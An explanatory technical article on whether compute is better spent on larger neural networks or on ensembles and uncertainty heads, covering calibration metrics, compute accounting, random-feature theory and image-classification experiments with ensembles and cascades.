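# Larger Models or Uncertainty Methods: Which Buys More Robustness per Unit of Compute

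## The choice and how it is measured

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and produces a prediction, usually a probability for each possible answer. Most networks make more mistakes under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data they are used on and their training data. When their accuracy falls, their confidence often does not fall with it. The 2020 tutorial *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, describes this pattern as overconfident mistakes. A robust system keeps its accuracy and a sensible level of confidence when the data change.

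Engineers can improve robustness in two broad ways. They can train a larger network, or they can keep their current one (the base network) and add an uncertainty method, which is any technique for expressing how uncertain a prediction is. Both take computing power, so a team with a fixed budget has to divide it between them.

Suppose a team has enough compute to train four networks with N adjustable parameters each. It can train all four and average their predictions, or it can train one network with 4N parameters. The two options need about the same amount of arithmetic if they use the same training data and an ordinary dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. Which option comes out ahead depends on how the team measures quality and which resources it counts.

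### Ensembles and uncertainty heads

The four-network option is a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell gave the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They train several copies of one network design separately, each from different random weights and on the whole training set in a different random order. They use five copies, or members, by default. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities, so if four members give "cat" 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the ensemble gives it 0.6. A single network can also output 0.6, but only the ensemble shows how much its members disagree. Bagging, an older technique, trains each member on a random resample of the data. It made results worse in their experiments, and they point out that such a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. Some later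 studies average the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed, but Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues found in *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) that this choice hardly affects accuracy.

An uncertainty head is a small extra output stage on a base network. The simplest kind, used in networks that predict a number, outputs a best guess μ and a variance σ². Training minimises ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/2σ², where y is the true value. A larger variance reduces the penalty for a miss but raises the first term, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error. Heads are easy to combine with ensembles. If two members guess 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the ensemble's mean is 12 and its variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the heads and 4 from the members' disagreement. For classifiers, Tran and colleagues describe an output layer built on a Gaussian process, a statistical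 model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. A linear probe needs even less compute. It is a single layer that reads the base network's internal activations and outputs a score. An epinet is a small attached network that takes a random index as an extra input, so that varying the index varies the prediction. Because a head adds little compute, the fair comparison is with a base network only slightly larger, not one four times the size.

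### What counts as better

As an example, two classifiers each sort ten inputs into two classes. Network A gets nine right, so its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 90%. It always gives its chosen class a probability of 99.9%. Network B gets eight right, so its accuracy is 80%, and it always gives its chosen class a probability of 80%.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it holds. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 48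 are correct, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 26 are correct. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 8 points, or 0.08. Network A has a calibration error of 0.099, and network B has an error of zero.

A useless model can have a low calibration error. Tran and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.3 for each of ten cases, three of which are positive. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the cases apart. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) adds that the binned estimate of calibration error is statistically biased, possibly by a different amount for each model, which makes small differences between models hard to trust.

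Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over examples, and lower is better. It depends on both accuracy and confidence. Network A has a loss of about 0.001 on each of its nine correct answers and 6.9 on its one mistake, for an average of 0.69. Network B has a loss of 0.22 on each of its eight correct answers and 1.61 on each of its two mistakes, so its average is lower, at 0.50, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

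The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the first class is correct, scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. Unlike log-loss, the Brier score has a maximum, so one confident mistake cannot dominate the average. A again scores better, 0.20 against 0.32. Published Brier scores are not all on the same scale. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of classes, while Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, do not, so a score of 0.084 on a ten-class dataset in the second paper would be 0.0084 in the first.

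| | Network A | Network B | Network A after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-loss | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Brier score (summed over classes) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a fix that takes little compute. It divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant, which engineers tune on held-out data. This changes the network's confidence but not the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Here it lowers A's 99.9% to 90%, and A then beats B on log-loss as well. Ashukha and colleagues found that the ranking of real ensembling methods by log-loss can change with the temperature, and they argue that any comparison by log-loss should use each model's best temperature. If an ensemble's only advantage over a large network is better confidence levels,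 and one tuned constant gives the large network the same levels, then the ensemble's extra members add very little.

The measures diverge in real networks as well as in toy examples. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log-loss on the same test data got worse as the network became overconfident. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a recent case among networks for spreadsheet-like data. An ensemble that used a small trained model to combine its members' outputs stayed competitive on accuracy but had the worst calibration of any ensemble in the test. Its calibration error was 0.0272, against 0.0236 for the best-calibrated single network. The gap is small, but calibration in that test varied with the method of combining members, not with the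 amount of compute. The ensemble that used the most compute needed 253 times as much as that single network for a marginal gain in accuracy.

Researchers test behaviour on unfamiliar data in two ways. In the first, the classes stay the same but the images change, through blur, fog or a new source of photographs. Every measure above still applies, and researchers can also calculate effective robustness, which is performance on the shifted data beyond what performance on ordinary test data predicts. In the second, the inputs belong to none of the known classes. No answer is correct, so the best a model can do is flag the input as unfamiliar, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Typically, researchers take a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and mix photographs of house numbers into the test images.

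The usual score for detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Researchers sometimes use the same area to measure how well a model's uncertainty picks out its own mistakes, but Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing models that way, because each model makes different mistakes and so faces a different detection problem. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the same problem for every model, so that comparison is fair. All these measures take one input at a time. A few studies also score joint predictions, which give a probability to a combination of labels on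 several inputs.

### What counts as the same budget

A matched comparison gives both options the same budget, which can be measured in several common ways. One is inference FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations needed to process one input. For an ensemble, this is the sum over its members. Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare an ensemble of two mid-sized EfficientNet image networks with the largest network in that family. The ensemble reached the same accuracy with 20.5 billion operations instead of 37 billion. Another measure is training compute, which grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training data.

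Total parameters determine how much memory the system needs. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares one standard image network of 36.8 million parameters with sixteen networks a quarter as wide, each with about a sixteenth as many parameters, so the totals match. On CIFAR-100, the single network reached 80.6% accuracy and the sixteen together reached 82.52%.

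Latency is the time a user waits for an answer. Ensemble members can run in parallel on separate devices, in which case the ensemble's latency is that of its slowest member. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule in its search for ensembles to suit a phone's speed. For language models, the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes the wait for the whole answer from the wait for the next token, or word fragment. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities token by token has to wait for its slowest member at every token.

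These counts can rank the same two options differently. Suppose each of the four networks has one billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens. The table compares them with two single networks, giving the counts relative to one member. It assumes that the time to answer grows in proportion to the number of parameters and that each network runs on its own device.

| | Four networks of 1 billion, 20 billion tokens | One network of 4 billion, 20 billion tokens | One network of 2 billion, 40 billion tokens |
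|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Inference FLOPs per token | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Latency, members in parallel | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The right-hand column, from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), shows the case where the larger model also gets more training data. The most efficient way to use more compute when training a language model is to increase parameters and data together. The compute for S members can therefore train a single network √S times as large on √S times as much data, which for four members means doubling both. That network takes as much compute to train as the four-member ensemble and half as much to run, but it takes twice as long to respond as an ensemble whose members run in parallel. It is cheaper for a team that pays by the operation, while the ensemble better suits a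 team that has spare devices and needs fast responses.

A single network given extra data is also harder for an ensemble to beat. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that, if their fitted trends hold, an ensemble overtakes a single network of equal training compute once its members are large enough, and that the members must be larger still when the single network gets extra data. In their experiments, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger network under either way of matching.

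Extra data may not exist. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) assumes this, so it holds the training text fixed and compares several networks of 300 million parameters with one larger network. The image studies above also use the same training set for both sides. These comparisons suit a team with a small, closed dataset, while the right-hand column is more relevant to a team that can always collect more text.

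Speed on real hardware does not follow the ratios in the table exactly. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, point out that a FLOP count leaves out memory access and the order in which operations must run, so a network with fewer operations can be the slower one. They also show that the ranking of designs can depend on the measure used. The Switch Transformer, which sends each input through only a small part of its parameters, does worse than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters but better than one with the same FLOPs. Ensembles depart less from the ratios. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that a small ensemble was moderately slower, both in training and in use, than one wide network with the same total number of parameters.

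Average compute per input can also differ from the worst case. Wang and colleagues turned ensembles into cascades, which run members one at a time and stop as soon as the running average is confident enough. If 70% of inputs stop after the first of two equal members, the average input uses 1.3 members' worth of compute instead of 2, though a hard input still uses 2. None of these counts includes tuning. Chirkova and colleagues searched for good training settings separately at each network size. Without such a search, splitting a network could appear to help only because the settings happened to suit the smaller networks.

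Some studies instead compare models matched on performance. Abe and colleagues paired an ensemble of four small image networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score, 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. This design is well suited to testing whether ensembles behave differently from single networks of equal quality, but it doesn't establish which uses less compute. Abe and colleagues leave the choice between them to practitioners, based on their parameter or FLOP budget.

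### Tran's case for comparing frontiers

In the 2021 workshop talk *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B*, Dustin Tran, a Google researcher and co-author of the 2020 tutorial, complained that many papers on uncertainty methods ignore the extra compute those methods use. Tran said they fix a network design, add a method that improves its log-loss, and compare the result with the original network. Tran argued that if an ensemble of ten were compared with a model scaled up tenfold, the improvements would "significantly diminish or vanish altogether."

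Tran's remedy was to compare frontiers. A frontier is the curve of the best score achievable at each level of compute, and a method is an advance only if it raises the curve at some level. Suppose a base network scores 80 on some measure of robustness, an ensemble of ten such networks scores 83, and a single network with ten times the compute scores 84. Compared with the base network, as is usual, the ensemble gains three points. But it is one point below the frontier, because the larger network scores higher with the same compute. If the larger network had scored 82, the ensemble would have raised the frontier.

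The abstract of the talk gives no figures for how far the gains shrink, so it is more useful as a standard of evidence than as a finding. The abstract's standard is performance as a function of compute, but Tran's slides plot the frontier against the number of parameters. One of the methods on the slides, BatchEnsemble, gives every member the same large weight matrices and a few small vectors of its own. Its parameter count barely grows with the number of members, but each input still passes through the network once per member. A plot against parameters therefore makes the extra members look as if they add almost no compute, when a four-member version uses about as many inference FLOPs as four networks.

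In their slides from the same year, *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*, Tran and Nado reported that ensembles improve uncertainty and robustness across the whole frontier, and that large models achieve the best results on calibration and out-of-distribution detection. These findings are compatible because ensembling can help a network of any size and still help it less than spending the same compute on making it larger.

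## What theory says about one large model against many small ones

Averaging several networks reduces the variance part of their error but not the bias. Suppose a team trains the same network many times, changing only the random seed, to predict a number whose true value is 10. Half of the copies predict 11 and half predict 15. Their average prediction is 13, which is off by 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each copy's prediction is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4. The squared bias and the variance add up to 13, the mean squared error of a single copy, which is the average of the squared errors 1 and 25.

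An average of K independent copies has the same bias and 1/K of the variance, so its expected squared error is

squared bias + variance / K.

Here, four copies reduce the error from 13 to 10 and a thousand reduce it to just over 9, but no number of copies brings it below 9. Bias in this sense covers everything the copies share, including their training data. An unrepresentative training set skews every copy the same way, and averaging over seeds cannot correct that.

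A larger network can lower both parts. In the table below, which uses made-up figures, a team has enough compute for either four small networks or one network four times the size.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small network | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average of four small networks | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| One large network, case A | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| One large network, case B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

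In case A, the extra size lowers the variance only from 0.08 to 0.05, and the ensemble does better. In case B, the variance falls to a quarter, as it does under averaging, so the large network does better because its bias is lower. An ensemble can do better only if seed variance falls more slowly than size grows, and the gap is large enough to make up for any bias that the larger network removes.

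### Disagreement and the Brier score

The Brier score is a squared error, so the same reasoning applies to classifiers. Abe and colleagues show that the average member's Brier score minus the ensemble's score exactly equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If we write a member's probabilities as a vector f and the truth, again coded as 1s and 0s, as a vector y, the member's score is |f|² − 2f·y + 1. Across members, the last two terms average to the ensemble's values, so they cancel in the subtraction. This leaves the mean of |f|² minus the squared length of the mean f, which is the summed variance.

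The four members from the earlier example, which gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, illustrate the identity. If the only other class is "not cat" and the photograph does show a cat, their Brier scores are 0.02, 0.08, 0.32 and 1.62, for an average of 0.51. The ensemble's probability of 0.6 scores 0.32. The gap of 0.19 equals the variance of the four predictions, summed over both classes. If the photograph does not show a cat, the average member scores 0.91 and the ensemble 0.72, and the gap is again 0.19. A team can therefore calculate the gain from averaging without knowing the right answers.

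This gain is measured against the average member, which is a weak baseline. Disagreement can rise while the ensemble gets worse. If the second member gave "cat" 0.2 instead of 0.8, the variance would rise slightly, to 0.205, and the ensemble's score on the cat photograph would worsen from 0.32 to 0.605. The identity also doesn't show how a larger network would score. To compare the two options, theorists need a model whose bias and variance they can calculate at every size.

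### Random-feature regression

The usual choice is random-feature regression, which works like a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights keep their random starting values. Each hidden unit turns the input x into one number, called a feature, such as max(0, v·x) for a random vector v. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the features into a prediction. It minimises the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared output weights. The constant λ is called the ridge, and a larger ridge gives smoother predictions that fit the training data less closely.

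In an ensemble, each member draws its own random features, and all members train on the same examples. Below, N is the number of features in a member, K the number of members, M = KN the total number of features, and P the number of training examples. A model with more features than examples is overparameterised, and without a ridge penalty it can fit its training data exactly. As N grows, the model depends less on which features were drawn and converges to the infinitely wide model, which is the same for every seed.

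### Dividing a fixed number of features

Ruben, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles* that a single model is the best use of a fixed total number of features. If the ridge penalty is tuned separately for each ensemble size, splitting those features among more models raises the expected error on new data. The only exception is a task on which the model can learn nothing.

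Their proof compares the options at equal bias. Each model has an effective threshold, set by its ridge and its size: it learns patterns in the data that are stronger than the threshold and mostly misses weaker ones. For a given training set size, bias depends only on this threshold. When a team merges K small models into one large model, it can raise the ridge until the threshold is back where it was, so the bias stays the same and only the variance changes. In their formula, the variance left after averaging is proportional to

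1 / (M − Kd),

multiplied by a second factor that also grows as the members shrink. Here d is roughly the number of patterns that each member learns. Every member has to learn the same d patterns with its own features, so a larger number of members means more duplicated work. With 4,000 features in total and d = 500, this expression is 1/3,500 for one model and 1/2,000 for four, which is 75% larger. Choosing a new ridge for the single model can then only widen its lead.

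The penalty nearly disappears when every member is heavily overparameterised. With 40,000 features and the same d, splitting the model in four raises the expression by only 4%. Ruben and colleagues show that when the labels have no noise and the ridge is small, the error depends, to a first approximation, only on the total number of features, KN. Four models of 10,000 features then perform almost as well as one of 40,000, so a team could choose between them on other grounds, such as latency.

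The theorem applies to an approximate formula for the error. Other researchers have proved a bound on the formula's inaccuracy for a single model, but not yet for ensembles. Simulations support the formula in both cases. Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 features among varying numbers of ensemble members and trained them to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs of things people can ride, such as horses and ships, from photographs of things they can't, such as frogs. With the best ridge penalty in each case, the error rose with the number of members at every training set size. When training examples were scarce, the error rose very little until the number of features per member fell to about the number of examples.

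### When small members are good enough

Many members in practice have far fewer features than there are examples. For that case, Ruben and colleagues ask how the error falls as the total M grows, if the features per member grow as M^ℓ and the number of members as M^(1−ℓ). At ℓ = 1 all growth goes into size, and at ℓ = 0 it all goes into more members of a fixed size. The error falls as M^−s, where s is the smaller of these two exponents:

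- 2αℓ · min(r, 1), for the bias
- 1 − ℓ + 2αℓ · min(r, ½), for the variance after averaging

The constant α measures how quickly the available patterns weaken from strongest to weakest. The constant r measures how much the right answer depends on the strong patterns, so a higher r means an easier task. At ℓ = 0, member size is fixed and the bias exponent is zero, so adding more members can't reduce the error below a certain level.

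Suppose α = 1.5 and the budget grows 16-fold. One team puts all of it into a single model. Another builds an ensemble with ℓ = 0.75, making each member 8 times larger and doubling the number of members. On an easier task, with r = 0.8, the single model's error falls by a factor of 64 and the ensemble's by a factor of 45. On a harder task, with r = 0.4, the factors are 28 and 12. Ensembles of small members come close to the best rate only if r is above ½ and the members grow fast enough, and they come closest when α is just above 1.

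Neither real task that Ruben and colleagues measured meets the condition. They estimate r at 0.038 for CIFAR-10 and 0.14 for handwritten digits, both far below ½. Bias dominates in these tasks, and only larger members reduce it. The single model's advantage on CIFAR-10 is modest, though, because random features learn the task so slowly. With the estimated constants, a 16-fold larger budget would lower the error by about 24% if spent on a single model and by about 19% under the mixed plan.

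### Why a large ensemble resembles one wide model

Tuning the ridge penalty is one way to make the comparison tractable. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) instead study overparameterised ensemble members with little or no ridge penalty, which they consider closer to practice. Their main result is that an infinite ensemble of such members makes the same prediction as one infinitely wide model at every input.

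The argument splits the features of a new input into two parts. The first part is the best linear guess from the features of the training inputs, taken over all possible random features. Suppose that guess is half the feature of training input A plus half the feature of training input B. Every member fits the training labels exactly, so this part contributes half of A's label plus half of B's, whichever features the member drew. If the labels are 10 and 14, the contribution is 12, which is also the prediction of the infinitely wide model. The second part is the remainder, which the training inputs do not account for, and its effect changes with the seed. Four members might therefore predict 12.8, 11.1, 12.4 and 11.7. If the remainder's effect is zero on average, the ensemble converges on 12.

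The average is exactly zero for Gaussian features, whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, because the remainder is then independent of the training features. Dern and colleagues state exact equality for a much wider class, in which the remainder and the training features are only uncorrelated. A small example shows that this claim is too strong. With one training input, the remainder's effect is proportional to the sum over features of the training part times the remainder, divided by the sum of the squared training parts. Suppose each member has two features, and for each feature the product is +0.5 when the squared training part is 0.5 and −0.5 when it is 1.5, with equal chances. The products average zero, but the ratio is 1 a quarter of the time, 0 half of the time and −1/3 a quarter of the time, which averages 1/6. The equality is therefore approximate in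 general, with a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. In one of their simulations, the average of 10,000 members with 200 features each was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model.

For a finite budget, Dern and colleagues bound the difference between an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features. The bound includes a term that does not shrink as the members get wider, so it cannot prove that the two converge. Comparing their variances is more informative. With Gaussian features and no ridge penalty, the variance of one model across random seeds is proportional to 1/(N − P − 1), where N is the number of features and P is the number of training examples. Given 100 examples, a model with 4,000 features has a variance proportional to 1/3,899, and the average of four models with 1,000 features each has a variance proportional to 1/3,596, which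 is only 8% higher. The bias is the same for both, so the single model is only slightly better.

Because the result holds for each individual input, it applies to shifted data as well as to ordinary test data. In this setting, an ensemble provides no robustness that a wide model lacks, and the wide model will share any errors the ensemble makes on shifted inputs.

### What the members' variance measures

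If the average member predicts what the infinitely wide model predicts, then a member's variance is its expected squared distance from that model, so it measures how far the prediction would move with added capacity. Abe and colleagues had already found that, on images, the inputs that gain from ensembling are largely those that gain from a larger network.

Usually, though, people want an uncertainty estimate to measure how many different answers the training data leave open. Gaussian features give a version of this. With them, the variance among members' predictions at a new input is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure that is typically larger far from the training data. Disagreement therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian measure. But the scale of the disagreement depends on the number of features, so widening the members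 shrinks it towards zero even with no new data.

With other features, the ranking can also fail. Dern and colleagues construct two test inputs with the same Bayesian variance at which the members' variances differ by a factor of 16/9. In their simulations with features of the form max(0, v·x), the two measures also varied across the input range in clearly different ways. The theory gives no general guarantee that high disagreement marks a shortage of data, so a team that uses disagreement to decide when to stop a machine or call a doctor needs to test it on that decision.

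### How far the assumptions reach

Regularisation matters most near the point where a model has just enough features to fit its training data. With 1,000 examples, Gaussian features and no ridge, the formula above gives a model with 1,010 features 111 times the variance of a model with 2,000. Splitting the 1,010 features between two members moves both away from this spike in variance. The ensemble can then easily outperform the single unregularised model, but so could a single model with a sensible ridge. Ruben and colleagues conclude that, for linear models like these, any benefit from ensembling at a fixed parameter count is a symptom of overfitting.

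Ensembling still helps a team that can't do much tuning. In the CIFAR-10 simulations, ensembles stayed near their best error over a wider range of ridge values than a single model did. Dern and colleagues give a reason why averaging can replace some tuning. They show that an infinite ensemble of members with fewer features than examples behaves like ridge regression, even if no member has a ridge. For overparameterised members with a small ridge λ, they show that the infinite ensemble differs from the infinitely wide model by at most an amount proportional to λ.

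Both sets of results use squared error, and other measures behave differently. For log-loss, an ensemble is never worse than its average member, but the gap between them no longer equals the variance. In the cat example, the gap is 0.27 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.32 if it does not. For accuracy, an ensemble can be worse than its average member. If each of three members has a 40% chance, depending on its seed, of classifying a hard two-class input correctly, a majority vote is right only 35% of the time. In simulations by Ruben and colleagues, classification mistakes followed a pattern similar to the one for squared error, but the theorem does not cover them. Neither theory covers calibration, because the models output a single number rather than probabilities.

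The assumption of fixed features is the hardest to carry over to real networks. A network whose weights barely move during training behaves much like a random-feature model, but most useful networks change their features to suit the task. This could favour either one large model or many small ones. Feature learning might strengthen the patterns that matter, which would raise r and let small members come closer to the best rate. But a larger network might learn features that no small member has room for, and then averaging could not make up the difference. Different seeds might also lead to different features, and then the average member need not resemble a wide network. Members could also specialise by training on different data, a possibility that Ruben and colleagues leave open.

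Ruben and colleagues tested networks that learn their features, scaling weights and learning rates so that training stays similar at every width. On CIFAR-10, they divided the parameters of a small convolutional network, and of a ResNet18 with about 30 million parameters, among several smaller networks. Accuracy fell with each further split when they tuned both the weight decay, which acts as the ridge, and the strength of feature learning, but when they tuned only the weight decay, three small networks beat two at one setting. Transformers trained briefly on web text also did worse the more they were split, although some language-model experiments that reuse a fixed training text depart from the theorem and favour ensembles.

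The three-layer networks that Dern and colleagues trained to predict Californian house prices fit the theory less closely. Ensembles did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters, but two large ensembles with different seeds made more similar errors than two large single networks did. By the theory, the two pairs should have been about equally alike. The researchers suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate. If they are right, seed variance in real networks can fall more slowly than size grows, and an ensemble needs that to beat a single network of the same total size.

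## Accuracy per FLOP on image classification

Theoretical results favour one large, well-tuned network over several smaller ones, but they don't settle whether this holds for networks that learn their own features. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups compared the two options on image classifiers, mostly by accuracy. They found that for the same compute, enlarging a small network adds more accuracy than adding a second one, but that past a certain size the second network adds more.

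### Where a second network overtakes extra size

Kondratyuk and colleagues trained 16-layer Wide ResNets, convolutional networks that engineers enlarge by widening the layers, on CIFAR-10, with eight copies at each of several widths. An ensemble of eight networks of width 2 reached about 95% accuracy, the same as one network of width 8, but used 80 million FLOPs instead of 150 million. A layer's arithmetic grows with the square of its width, so a network of width 2 needs about a sixteenth of the arithmetic of one of width 8, and eight of them need about half. Adding networks to an ensemble raised accuracy more slowly after the first two to four.

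They also tested EfficientNet networks on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNets are numbered from B0 upwards, and each step increases depth, width and image resolution together. An ensemble of two B3 networks was more accurate than one B4 and used fewer FLOPs. But ensembles of B0, the smallest network, were much less accurate than a single B1 for the same compute.

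Wang and colleagues tested the family up to B7, training each size four times and trying many combinations. The table gives some of their results, with compute in billions of FLOPs per image. The last column covers cascades, which skip some members on easy images.

| Single network | Accuracy | FLOPs | Ensemble of similar accuracy | Its FLOPs | Cascade of similar accuracy, average FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
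| B3 | 81.3% | 1.8 | Two B2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | One B3 and two B4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| B7 | 84.1% | 37 | Two B5 | 20.5 | 6.9 |

Ensembles of MobileNetV2, a family designed for phones, also needed more FLOPs than single networks of similar accuracy. The ensembles of large networks saved training time as well as FLOPs. Two B5 networks took 96 days of processor time to train, while one B7 took 160.

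Wang and colleagues suggest that large networks have little bias left, so variance makes up most of their error, but they did not measure either. Their accuracy figures point mainly to diminishing returns from enlarging a single network. Moving from B0 to B1 takes 1.8 times the compute and adds 2 points of accuracy, while moving from B5 to B7 takes 3.6 times the compute and adds only 0.8. The gain from adding a second copy shrinks more slowly, from about 1.3 points for B2 to 0.8 for B5. A third B5 adds only 0.2 points, so the gains from ensembling also diminish quickly as copies are added.

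### Cascades

The cascades that Wang and colleagues built handle each image as follows:

1. The first network classifies the image. If its highest class probability reaches a set threshold, the cascade outputs that answer and stops.
2. Otherwise the second network runs on the same image, and the cascade averages the two networks' raw scores.
3. If the highest probability from the average reaches the next threshold, the cascade stops. If not, it adds another network.
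4. After the last network, it outputs the average, however uncertain that is.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. If the first network labels an image "cat" with probability 0.95, the other two networks don't run. An image it labels "cat" with probability 0.55 goes to the second network, and if the two networks' average score for "cat" is 0.85, the third doesn't run. The researchers chose the thresholds after training by trying combinations on about 25,000 held-out images, so deciding when to stop required no extra training.

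The cascade that matches B7 consists of one B3 followed by three B5 networks. It stopped after the B3 on 67.3% of images and used all four networks on 5.5%. It averaged 6.9 billion FLOPs per image, 5.4 times fewer than B7, at 84.2% accuracy. Running all four networks on an image takes about 33 billion FLOPs, still slightly fewer than B7.

Part of that saving comes from stopping early, which is also possible with a single large network. If a B7 replaced the three B5 networks and the first threshold stayed the same, the average would be 1.8 + 0.327 × 37, or about 14 billion FLOPs, which is 2.7 times fewer than running B7 on every image. The B5 networks account for the remaining factor of two. The researchers searched every sequence of two to four EfficientNets, including a B3 followed by a B7, and still selected the separate B5 networks.

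A cascade can also use a single network, which runs first at its normal image resolution and then, if it is uncertain, at a higher one. A B6 used this way matched B7's accuracy with 22.8 billion FLOPs, 1.6 times fewer than B7 uses.

The cascade also ran faster than B7 on real hardware. On a Google TPU chip, the average time to process a single image was 23.2 milliseconds for the cascade and 126.6 for B7. When images were processed in batches, the cascade's throughput was 3.5 times as high. Cascades also helped small networks, where ordinary ensembles had failed, although they reduced computation for MobileNetV2 by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. For vision transformers, which have a different design, a two-network cascade matched the largest model's accuracy and ran 2.3 times as fast.

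The cascade that matched B5 used 3.4 billion FLOPs on average but 14.2 billion on the hardest images, more than B5's 10.3 billion. When the researchers limited the compute allowed on any one image, they found another cascade that needed at most 9.8 billion FLOPs and averaged 3.6 billion, only 0.2 billion more than the first.

These comparisons depend on how good the single networks are. At around 0.6 to 0.7 billion FLOPs, a better single design did about as well as a cascade of ordinary ones. OFA, a network found by automated search, reached 80.0% accuracy with 0.60 billion FLOPs, while a cascade of EfficientNets reached 80.1% with an average of 0.67 billion.

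### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

Chirkova and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and varied how many networks they were divided among. They changed only the width of the networks, so for their image classifiers the different splits also use nearly the same number of FLOPs. Besides the Wide ResNet whose sixteen-way split gained almost two points on CIFAR-100, they tested VGG, an older convolutional design, and a transformer that translates German into English. Splitting helped all three except at the smallest parameter budgets. As the budget grew, the best split had more networks, and each network was also larger.

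In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, the same group explain this pattern with fitted curves. For one image, let μ be the average probability that members give to the correct class, and σ² the variance of that probability across seeds. The expected log-loss of an ensemble of n members is then approximately

−log μ + σ² / (2μ²n).

With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, the first term is 0.511 regardless of the number of members. The second is about 0.014 for four members and 0.007 for eight. Doubling the ensemble therefore halves the excess over the limit, and measured curves for whole test sets fell almost that fast. For a single network after temperature scaling, the excess over its own limit fell roughly as the inverse square root of the parameter count, so halving it took four times the parameters. Adding members reduces the excess faster, but the members' size sets the limit, so the best split tends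 to use several medium-sized networks.

The curves are regular enough that the researchers could use six trained networks of each size to predict how larger ensembles would score and which split of the parameters would be best. Most of the predicted splits were either the best one or next to it, with a negligible difference in log-loss. Four networks sharing four times VGG's usual number of parameters, run one after another, took 132 seconds to process the test data and 64 seconds per pass through the training data. A single network took 111 and 42 seconds.

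### How much depends on limited data

All of these experiments reused a fixed set of images many times. Chirkova and colleagues trained each classifier for 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR images. A large network trained this way can overfit, and averaging then reduces errors that more data or better regularisation might have prevented.

Kondratyuk and colleagues switched off AutoAugment, which distorts training images in automatically chosen ways, to see overfitting more clearly. Wang and colleagues kept the networks' original training procedures and still found that ensembles did better at large sizes, so the missing augmentation cannot fully explain the ensembles' advantage.

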